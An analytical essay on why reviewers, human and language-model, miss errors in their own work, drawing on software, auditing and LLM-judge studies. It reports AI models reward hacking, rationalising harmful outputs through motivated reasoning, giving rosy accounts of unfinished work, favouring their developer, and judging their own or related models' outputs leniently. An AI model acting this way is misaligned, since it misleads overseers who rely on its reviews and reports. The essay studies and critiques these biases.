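Experiments that test self-review by planting errors in people's writing may overestimate how many of their own errors people find. A writer who remembers her sentence can notice that someone has changed it, but remembering it doesn't help her find a mistake she made herself, because she remembers the sentence with the mistake in it.

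### Shared errors without a shared stake

None of these experiments shows two people missing the same thing because they have the same gap in knowledge. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested whether 27 programs failed independently, comes closer because each programmer wrote only one program and had no stake in the others. The programmers were students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, who were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

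Each program first had to pass 200 test cases. The experimenters used a different set for each program so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. In the main test, they judged each program's results against those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only about 7 in 10,000. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed together, which would practically never happen if programs with that failure rate failed independently. When three programs voted, the majority failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with no more than about 1.5 in a million if their failures had been independent.

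The students also gave very similar answers when the experimenters asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Most of the students had underestimated how reliable their own programs were, so there was little sign that they overrated their work. Missing knowledge may not explain all of the shared failures, since the students might have known the relevant geometry and still made mistakes in the same difficult places.

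The result led to a long dispute. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), an advocate of this way of building software, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics blamed a casual development process and inadequate testing. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with stricter methods, in which the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance included only one identical pair.

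Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and this had happened in their own experiment, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the programs. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. As for quality, Knight and Leveson's programs had failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, though one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

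Their best argument was a replication in which a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA analysed 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The programmers had used a method closely related to the stricter UCLA one. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics, and he and Knight both co-wrote its paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

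The critics may still have been right that better methods make shared failures rarer. Knight and Leveson said nobody had yet compared methods on the same problem in a controlled experiment. But it would be very hard to show that shared failures had become rare enough for, say, aircraft software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

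Knight and Leveson also doubted that testers would catch the shared errors. They cited Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. They explained that people who write tests probably make the same common errors as people who write programs.

### Does a ban on self-review pay?

A ban on self-review removes the producer's knowledge from the review along with the producer's bias. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked for evidence of harm from letting auditors do other work for their clients. They studied companies that had corrected their published accounts, or "restated" them, between 1995 and 2000, and compared the fees these companies had paid their auditors for other services with the fees paid by similar companies that hadn't restated.

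Kinney and colleagues found that restatements were not significantly more common among companies whose auditors also designed their financial information systems or did their internal auditing. They should be more common there if auditors go easy on their own firm's work. Higher fees for other, unspecified services went with more restatements, while higher fees for tax services went with fewer.

The tax result fits what commenters had told the SEC, that auditors learn something useful from their other work. A firm that prepares a client's tax return has to work out where the income came from and which expenses are real. When it audits the same transactions, it may already know which look odd. In the terms used earlier, the other work increases the auditor's sensitivity, even if the fee for it raises the reporting threshold.

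Suppose an auditor who knows the client well has a sensitivity of 2, and her interest raises her threshold from 1 to 1.5. She catches 69% of errors and wrongly flags 7% of correct items. An outsider with no interest but less knowledge has a sensitivity of 1 and sets his threshold at 0.5, halfway between the averages for correct and wrong work. He also catches 69% of errors but wrongly flags 31% of correct items, so replacing her with him would make the audit worse. If her interest raised her threshold to 2.5, she would catch only 31% of errors, and most clients' shareholders would presumably prefer the outsider. Whether a ban improves audits depends on how large the bias is compared with the knowledge lost, which will vary with the kind of work.

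The restatement figures are inconclusive about auditors. Companies that buy tax services from their auditors may have been better run to begin with. Restatements also include only errors that someone found and the company publicly corrected, so an auditor who helps hide errors could make the record look better. The lack of a significant association for systems design and internal auditing is weak evidence that those services were harmless, and it is not evidence that auditors can judge their own work impartially.

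Even a complete ban on other services would leave the client paying for the audit itself. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that the American system failed to make auditors truly independent, and that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. The experiment with the 139 auditors supports their concern, because those who imagined that the company had hired them were more lenient even though none of the auditors was checking their own earlier work.

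### From these people to other reviewers

These experiments are better evidence that each cause exists than of how much it matters in other settings. Only one used professionals doing something like their usual job, and the cases it gave them were hypothetical. An experienced engineer reviewing her own design may be more careful than someone earning 70 cents for a set of logic problems, but she also has more to lose by finding a mistake.

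Shared failures are likely in almost any group of reviewers with similar training, but evidence of motivated bias in one kind of reviewer doesn't establish it in another, such as a language model. The proofreading results depend on how people remember and read text, so they are a poor guide to a reviewer that processes text differently.

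## Does a language model have a stake in approving its own work?

The programmer with the Friday bonus earned money by approving his own program. A language model earns nothing, has no career, and normally starts each session with no record of its earlier verdicts. It might therefore seem that a model can't show motivated bias, and that its failures at self-review must come from missing knowledge or the attribution effect.

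That argument assumes that an interest must be something the reviewer feels or expects to gain from. But motivated bias only requires that something at stake in the verdict distorts it, and training can cause this. If a developer has rewarded a model thousands of times for favourable verdicts, the model may keep giving them after the rewards stop. Like a biased person, it may also stop searching early or produce arguments for the convenient answer. People don't need to expect a reward that depends on the verdict either, since Moore's agents favoured their own side even on a flat fee.

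A model may, however, approve its own work out of habit rather than interest. If it calls nearly everything correct, it will approve its own work along with everyone else's, whatever the consequences. A researcher can test for an interest by keeping the work the same and reversing the consequences, so that the verdict that was welcome is now unwelcome. If the model's verdicts reverse too, something is working like an interest, whether or not the model feels anything. If they stay the same, a fixed habit is enough to explain them.

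A language model could have something like an interest in approving its own work if training rewarded it for passing a check that it influences, if it learned a habit of presenting tasks as finished, or if it favors itself or its developer's other models. The interest of the people who choose the reviewing model, write its instructions and set its pass mark could have the same effect.

### Rewards for passing a check

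In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt with a reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This goes wrong if the model can raise its score without doing better work. Suppose a model writes both programs and their tests, and each program that passes earns one point. If 60 of 100 programs are correct, careful tests earn 60 points and tests that pass everything earn 100. Training will then favour the lax tests, although nobody intended it. If the developer's own hidden tests decide the reward, careful checking earns more reward because the model can fix its errors before submitting. The reward can therefore make self-review more careful or more lax, as reputation and fees can for an auditor.

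A researcher can test whether a reward biases a model's reviews by training copies of the model on different rewards and comparing how they judge the same thing. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, did something close to this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. They trained it separately for five tasks, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests, choosing a safe option, choosing a risky one, choosing an immediate payoff, or choosing a larger delayed one. They then gave each trained model principles that opposed its training and told it to check its planned response against them.

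As training went on, the models broke the principles more often, and in their written reasoning they increasingly distorted the principles to fit the answers they were being trained to give. One model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help combat racism. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning. They had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate from 1 to 5 how genuine the reasoning was. When one of the researchers rated 50 of the same examples by hand, the two ratings matched exactly on 27 and were within a point on 46.

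The opposing pairs are the most useful part of the design. A gap in knowledge might make a model misjudge risk, but it wouldn't explain why two initially identical models came to favour safe options after one reward and risky options after the other. Moore's comparison of buyers' and sellers' agents worked the same way.

Howe and Carroll's test sets each had only about 60 examples, and in four of the five tasks the instructions told the model to state what it believed was the right answer before going through the principles, which encourages it to defend an answer it has already given. When they simply told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly. A simpler account is that training made one answer very likely and the reasoning is just text that leads from the principles to that answer. The review would still be biased, but the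 model would not be weighing the consequences of its verdict. They also rewarded the answers, not the approval of them, so the experiment shows that a reward *can* distort a model's check of its own work, but not how often ordinary training does so.

A model's scores for its own work can also rise without further training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan and colleagues (2024) had one model both write and grade essays, with a different prompt for each role. The grader scored each draft and gave feedback, and the writer revised the essay in the same conversation. Human raters applied the same criteria, but the model's scores diverged from theirs, which the paper calls reward hacking. The model's weights didn't change, so no reward could have made the grader more lenient during the process. The feedback may have shown the writer what this grader scores highly,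 and a grader with the writer's weights would overlook many of the writer's weaknesses. Rising self-awarded scores are therefore poor evidence that a model has a stake in approving its own work.

If a reward causes the problem, a different reward should reduce it. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to follow its main answer with a confession, an account of where it had failed to do what it was supposed to do. The reward for the confession depended only on honesty and didn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault didn't reduce the model's reward. The model often admitted faults that its main answer had concealed, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest.

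This works as a payoff test. If a model confesses to an error that it left out of its answer, it had some evidence of the error, so a shared blind spot can't explain the omission. An error the model can't recognise won't appear in the confession, however large the reward for honesty. The method also needs a judge to decide whether a confession is honest, and a judge with the same blind spots as the model would reward a sincere but mistaken report that there were no errors.

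### A habit of presenting work as finished

People who rate a model's work often see little more than its closing report. If they can't check the work and they rate "I fixed the bug and all the tests pass" above "I fixed part of it and couldn't test the rest", training will favour the first report whether or not it is true. The model may then report success out of habit.

Anthropic described its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in a *System Card* (2026). It reported that the model's reasoning contained more and more speculation about graders during training, including in some tasks that gave no clear sign that anyone would grade them. The worry is that such a model has learned to aim for the appearance of success. But speculation about a grader isn't a false report, and a model that guesses correctly what a grader wants may also do better work.

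Models can lean towards approval even when the work is someone else's and nobody has mentioned a consequence. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated this lean by assuming that a judge model gives the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub> and otherwise says "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>. For Llama 2 70B, P<sub>c</sub> was 0.66 and P<sub>+</sub> was 0.99. On that assumption, it would pass about 34% of wrong answers (0.34 × 0.99) and reject only about 0.3% of right ones (0.34 × 0.01). A high threshold for reporting errors produces the same pattern, and here it appeared without a stake in the verdict. Most of the judges also leaned towards approval, though JudgeLM-7B, with a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.19, leaned towards rejection and would reject about a quarter of right answers. These models are now old, but they show why a lenient self-review isn't by itself evidence of a stake.

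A researcher could test for a habit of writing rosy closing reports by asking a model to write one on another model's unfinished task. If the report is as rosy as the model's reports on its own work, the cause has little to do with who did the work, and handing the review to a different model with the same habit won't help.

### Preferences for itself and its relatives

A model might also favour work because of the name attached to it. Its training text contains opinions about particular models and companies, and developers deliberately shape its character. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, for example, covers how Claude should relate to Anthropic. Researchers can test for this bias by changing the name and keeping the work the same.

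Anthropic ran such a test for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, because it often uses Claude models to review records of other Claude models' behaviour and was concerned that they might judge them too leniently. Each model scored how safely an AI agent had behaved in a set of synthetic transcripts, some of which included an unacceptable action such as misleading the user. The prompt attributed the transcripts either to Claude or to another leading model. In fact, a small Claude model that was not being tested had written them all, so that no model would be reacting to its own style.

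Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably more lenient scores to transcripts labelled as Claude's. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell between Haiku and the Opus models. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

This may reflect a belief about quality rather than favouritism, because expecting fewer errors from an author also justifies a higher threshold. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had learned from its training text that Claude models behave well, it would judge a doubtful action more charitably under Claude's name. However, earlier models such as Haiku 4.5 favoured Claude more when the instructions reminded them that they were Claude. The reminder adds no evidence about how well Claude behaves, so the increase fits a preference better than a belief about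 quality, though the reminder may just have drawn attention to the label.

Two other experiments with coding agents gave conflicting results. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked agents to grade answers stored in a data file. One model had written all the answers, but the file credited them to different models. In a summary of the work, the researchers report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave higher scores to answers credited to Claude Opus 3 than to those credited to OpenAI's GPT-4o. But every agent they tested also gave higher scores to answers credited to more capable models, which suggests that the agents treated the credited model's name partly as evidence of quality.

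*The Quiet Bundling* describes a similar study in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex graded 25 pieces of Python code, randomly credited to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. The study found no meaningful evidence that either agent favoured its own company's code. Perhaps labels matter less for code because its quality is easier to see than that of a written answer, but neither study tested this.

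A model may also point out its conflict of interest. In *Bloom* (2025), Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues at Anthropic describe a tool that generates test scenarios automatically, which they used to measure what they call self-preferential bias in 16 models. In a typical scenario, the model had to choose the best of several research abstracts of similar quality, one of which it had supposedly written. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it could reason for longer before answering. This was because it more often pointed out the conflict and declined to judge its own option, not because it spread its choices more evenly. Declining avoids a biased verdict but doesn't provide an impartial one.

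Outside grading, Betley and colleagues found that Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI. A commenter on their summary had Claude Code reanalyse the released data, and objected that the gap varied about fivefold between three wordings of the question and that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave its lowest estimate when the company was Anthropic. The commenter treated Gemini as having no stake in Anthropic, but Google is a major investor in the company, so the comparison is not fully disinterested. The researchers replied that models often interpret the question as partly about the particular company. In their analysis, this explained the whole difference for Gemini but not for Claude, and Claude also favoured Anthropic in other tasks. For example, when a user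 considered leaving for a duller job at Anthropic, Claude cited more research playing down the value of interesting work. Comparing developers is still useful, because a model whose developer has no stake in a company can show how much of an apparent preference comes from what models generally believe about that company.

### Telling a model what depends on its verdict

The tests with names don't tell the judge what consequences its verdict will have. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) did so in *Context Over Content*. Three judge models classified the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, giving 18,240 verdicts. One set mentioned no consequences. The other three said, respectively, that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, and that high-scoring models would reach millions of users.

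The largest change came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It flagged 33.1% of one group of subtly harmful answers when the instructions mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when they mentioned release to millions of users. Most changes were only a few percentage points. Some results look like a change in threshold alone. When the instructions mentioned no consequences, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 38.7% of the same harmful answers and 10% of the corresponding safe ones. When low scores meant retraining, it flagged 32.7% and 7.3%. Its sensitivity, d′, was about 1.0 in both cases, while its threshold rose from 1.28 to 1.45. The difference is nine fewer harmful answers and four fewer safe ones flagged, out of 150 of each.

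Gupta, Nair and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but their count includes comparisons in which nothing changed. In their detailed results, the share of flagged answers fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Thirty of the 46 decreases came from one of the two collections of prompts. In the other, the share fell and rose almost equally often, and DeepSeek-V3 accounted for most of the decreases.

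They had expected judges to become stricter when a high score meant release to millions, since a harmful model would then do more damage, and they call the leniency a paradox. The leniency makes sense if the judge favours the model under review. A high score benefits that model in all three conditions, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a high score would hurt it. The experiment also had no condition with an irrelevant extra sentence, so the judges may have been reacting to any mention of audits and monitoring. Only the model under review had a stake in the score, and the experiment didn't include a judge reviewing its own work.

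Betley and colleagues reversed the consequences in a task that involved no reviewer. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that, in half the trials, would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In the other half, the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so the estimates of an unaffected model would favour the good cause half the time. Those of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those of GPT-5.6 about 58%. A fixed habit of guessing high or low can't produce this result, because the direction that favoured the good cause changed with the bet.

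The models' reasoning suggests how it happened. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million for the good cause. It began at 54 million, revised this to 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and stopped at 36 million, while stating that its answer was honest regardless of how the user had framed the question. Betley and colleagues found that models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side. This is a small-scale form of biased self-review, in which the model rechecks an unwelcome result and accepts a welcome one, much as the programmer with the bonus stopped testing after two orders had come out right.

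A simpler explanation is that the user had effectively told the model which answer he wanted, and the model complied. The commenter also raised this objection, adding that such a rough estimate can change a lot without the model stating anything it believes is false. Some variations support the objection. The bias was at or near its highest when the only consequence was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked, and Claude models still favoured the user when the estimate only decided which of the two would pick the charity. Johannes Treutlein, one of the researchers, replied that the user had asked for the most accurate estimate, and that the bias over who picked the charity was weaker than the original one. He agreed that it would be worth running a test in which the user's wishes conflict with the model's own values.

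*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) also provides evidence against a general tendency. It repeated four studies of political reasoning with language models, and models that weren't assigned a persona didn't reproduce the human pattern. But people in such studies have political loyalties, and a model without a persona may have no comparable preference to protect. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that models imitate human bias wholesale than against the idea that training has given them biases.

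Whether the model has values of its own or is pleasing the user matters less to someone deciding how to organise a review. In either case the model's verdict depends on its consequences, so hiding them from the model should help. Hiding them would not help with a model that simply calls most things correct. Reviews also usually leave less room for judgment than giraffe spots do, since running a program on an order of £50 gives either the right charge or the wrong one. A stake in the verdict should distort a review most where the reviewer has to use judgment, as with the accounting cases that Moore and colleagues gave their auditors.

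### The people who choose the reviewer

Even if a model has no preferences, its reviews can reflect those of the people who use it. A company that wants its product to do well may choose which model reviews it, what instructions the reviewer gets and which score counts as a pass. Suppose five prompts are equally defensible, and the scores they give a product vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. Choosing the prompt with the highest score raises the result by about 6 points on average, although no individual verdict is biased. People may do this without being dishonest, if they look for faults in a prompt only when the result disappoints them, as the models did with their estimates.

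In September 2026, Anthropic published a post on measuring the pace of AI development that included ratings of how much of its research AI leads. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The company has a commercial reason to want its models to look capable, and perhaps a reason to want the pace to look alarming or manageable, so it is hard to say whether its interests would raise or lower the ratings. The ratings could also be too high or too low because the models misunderstand research.

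The *Bloom* tests involved many such choices. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 to write the scenarios and judge the results, and counted a model as showing a behaviour when it scored at least 7 out of 10. They had good reason to use Opus 4.1 as the judge, since its scores agreed best with people's scores for 40 transcripts (a correlation of 0.86). They acknowledge that Claude judges probably did well partly because the team had refined the instructions by looking at those judges' mistakes. When they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned, the order of the four Claude models changed considerably, although Sonnet 4.5 ranked as least biased in nearly every version.

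Critics of Anthropic's system cards have raised concerns about both motivated bias and shared blind spots. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, points out that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 under time pressure to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it. The deadline gives the company a motive for bias. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

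An outsider could test whether the company's interest influenced its scores by choosing the judge, the instructions and the pass mark before seeing any results, then comparing the new scores with the company's. Replacing Claude with another developer's model might remove some shared assumptions, but the company would still have an interest in which rival model it picked.

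## Do language models rate a text higher because they wrote it?

A language model may rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, even when nobody tells it who wrote them or what depends on the verdict. This tendency is called self-preference. To test for it, researchers usually show a judge model two unlabelled answers to the same question, one of which it wrote earlier. Careful researchers show each pair in both orders, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first.

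If a judge model picks its own answer 70% of the time, we can't tell whether it is biased without knowing how often its answer was better. Researchers can ask people which answer is better, but people are expensive and disagree with one another. A definitive check, such as running a program, isn't available for many tasks. Researchers can also use other models as judges, but those models have biases of their own.

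*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how models ranked their own answers with how other models ranked them. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The bias for each answer is its average rank from the seven other models minus the rank from the model that wrote it. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its author puts it second, the bias is +2. If its author and the others rank it equally highly, the bias is zero.

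All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was smaller, between 0.5 and 0.6 places, when the models ranked whole consultations with a simulated patient.

A model judging answers might rank its own higher than other judges do because it recognises its own writing and favours it. Or it may prefer the kind of answer it writes, whoever the author is. A model that prefers long, cautious medical answers will presumably write them and also rank them highly. The answer may also contain an error that other judges notice but the model misses both when writing and when judging, which would be a shared blind spot. Only the first of these explanations could involve anything like a stake in the result.

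### Recognition and familiarity

Early research suggested that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied how three models judged news summaries, and found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. This doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since some property of the text could produce both.

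In the same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested that this property might be predictability. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to a model, based on the probabilities the model gives to its words. For a text of N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

where each p is the probability that the model gave to a word after reading the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, as if it had been choosing between two equally likely words each time. If it gave every word a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

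A model writes mostly by choosing words it considers likely, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges scored low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whoever wrote it. A model may therefore favour its own text simply because it favours any text that resembles what it would write.

Later evidence for recognition is weak. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two studies that found no consistent ability among ten models to recognise their own text. Ansari and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the author's name on every answer, and the bias shrank slightly, by 0.09 places. If the judges had favoured answers because they believed they had written them, the names should have increased the bias, unless the judges had already recognised their own answers or were trying to look fair.

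If judges prefer their own texts because the wording is familiar, that preference should disappear when the texts contain none of their wording. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, such as descriptions of an event or a character. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The selections were still distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made them 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

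Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average, but some of them had chosen well. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, and nearly every other judge also rated them among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. They also left out two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, compared with 0.18 with those two judges included.

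This result fits the familiarity explanation. It also suggests that judges don't favour ideas just because they would have chosen the same ones, though picking sentences from a list is a weak form of authorship.

### When the judge's answer really is better

A strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), tested this on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where researchers can check the answers. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers were correct.

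Subtracting the number of deserved wins isn't enough to correct for this. Suppose a judge's answer is the better one in 80 of 100 comparisons and the judge picks it 85 times, a surplus of five. The judge might have picked its own answer in 75 of the 80 comparisons it deserved to win and in 10 of the 20 it deserved to lose. It would then have favored its own answer in half the comparisons where that answer was worse, but the surplus would be only five because it also missed five deserved wins. More recent research therefore often uses only the comparisons that the judge's answer should lose.

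### Separating self-preference from ordinary mistakes

Even those comparisons can mislead, because they often involve questions the judge got wrong. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, so it may pick its own answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

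Suppose a judge has calculated that 17 × 24 is 398. When it compares 398 with the correct answer, 408, it chooses its own answer 45% of the time. When the researchers replace 398 with 418, another model's mistake, the judge chooses the wrong answer 40% of the time. It would therefore choose a wrong answer about 40% of the time even when it didn't write that answer. Only the other five percentage points could come from having written 398, so this control removes 40/45, or 89%, of the apparent self-preference.

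Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reproductions of four earlier experiments, mostly using open models from 2024. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. For example, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had chosen its own inferior answers to open-ended requests 49.8% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior answers just as often, so it was effectively choosing at random rather than favoring its own.

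On the two collections of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than their own. GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior.

The 89.6% figure is a plain average over 50 combinations of judge and task. It includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when the judge turns out to disfavour its own answers. Counting these as 100% would lower the average only to about 85%. A large percentage reduction can still leave a substantial bias. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers on a multiple-choice test 62% of the time, and the control removed 69% of this. The remaining 19 points would matter to anyone using the model as a judge, although the estimate comes from only 50 questions.

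The remaining bias also grew with model size. On the same test, it was 3 points for the version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (the weights described earlier), 10 for the 7-billion version, 13 for the 14-billion and 17 for the 32-billion. The smaller judges' apparent self-preference was mostly error, but the larger judges did prefer their own answers.

Part of that leaning might still be a shared blind spot. A judge may recognise the mistake in another model's wrong answer but miss the one in its own, because that mistake came from its own misunderstanding. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise, so different mistakes probably don't explain most of the remaining bias. The explanation given with the answer, or its wording, might explain it, and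 they suggest that a preference for certain styles of persuasion may be involved.

### Judges that mark themselves down

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. A choice counted only if the judge made it whichever answer came first. The researchers subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a designated answer when other models had written both.

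Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three had a self-preference near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%, a self-preference of −23 points.

Seven of the 20 models did poorly even at picking the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and Yang and colleagues consider the bias figures for these models practically meaningless. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, is among the three models with bias near zero, but it almost never made the same choice when the order of the answers was swapped. Of the other 13 models, six favoured their own answers, five disfavoured them and two showed no significant bias.

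The pairs may not have been as equal as they looked. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the *same* answer, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. Yang and colleagues say the baseline removes style preferences, but it doesn't remove them fully. Each answer in a baseline pair serves as the designated one equally often, so a judge's preference for long answers cancels out there. The preference still affects the score when the judge compares its own answers with shorter ones from other models. A score of +31 may therefore come from a judge that rates long answers higher and also tends to write them.

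To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. This was meant to stop one attractive feature from influencing the whole verdict. In four models that had strongly favoured themselves, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 70%, so the average fall for the other three was less than 20%. The judges still identified clearly better answers about as well as before.

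Asking a judge to reason before deciding was less successful. It sometimes slightly increased the bias in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and Roytburg and colleagues also found inconsistent effects. Giving the judge criteria isn't enough either, since Ansari and colleagues found self-preference with and without them. If Yang and colleagues' method works, it may be because the judge has to compare the answers directly on each point.

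### Tests that found little

Self-preference could also make a model reluctant to correct its own writing. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters. Four models wrote drafts, and the program identified drafts that broke an instruction and edits that fixed them. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected an edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new session.

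Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the experimenters say their sample can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 percentage points.

The comparison also couldn't separate the effect of authorship from differences in strictness, because the author and the other reviewer were always different models. All four models rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits to their own drafts, while the other reviewers rejected between 9% and 44%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. A model that was reluctant to accept edits to its own draft could therefore appear impartial if the other reviewer was even stricter. Having every other model judge each draft, as the experimenters suggest, would largely solve this problem.

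The authors' stated reasons don't suggest attachment to the original either. In 38 of 39 rejections, the author objected to a flaw in the edit, such as a spoiled rhyme scheme in a limerick. But another model classified these reasons, and a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its decision.

Żatuchin reanalysed a larger experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and each model then chose between every description and one written by a person. This gives 25 pairings of writer and judge. If models favour their own text, they should choose the model-written description more often in the five pairings where they judged their own work than in the other 20, after allowing for some models writing more attractively and some judges liking all model-written text more.

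For products, judges chose their own model's description 78.8% of the time and another model's 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of description, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of matching the five judges to the five writers, and 17 of them produced a difference at least as large, so the result could easily be chance.

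However, all five judges favored model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The original counts are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

### Preference for related models

Some of the best evidence for a remaining bias comes from comparing models' judgments with people's. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, covering relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each judge model, they measured how much more it favoured a related model's answers than people did. They then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges, so that a preference common to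 models in general wouldn't count as favouring a related model.

Nine of the 12 combinations of judge and related writer showed a positive bias, of between 5.2 and 11.0 points. But only two of the 12 involved a model judging its own answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B marked its own down by 3.2. GPT-4o-mini also marked down the answers of GPT-4, a related model, by 7.0 points.

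*Who Judges Matters* (2026) never let a judge score its own answers. According to Żatuchin, judges from four families of open models still favoured other members of their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. This preference can't come from judges recognising their own writing, but it could come from a style common to the family.

### Why the experiments disagree

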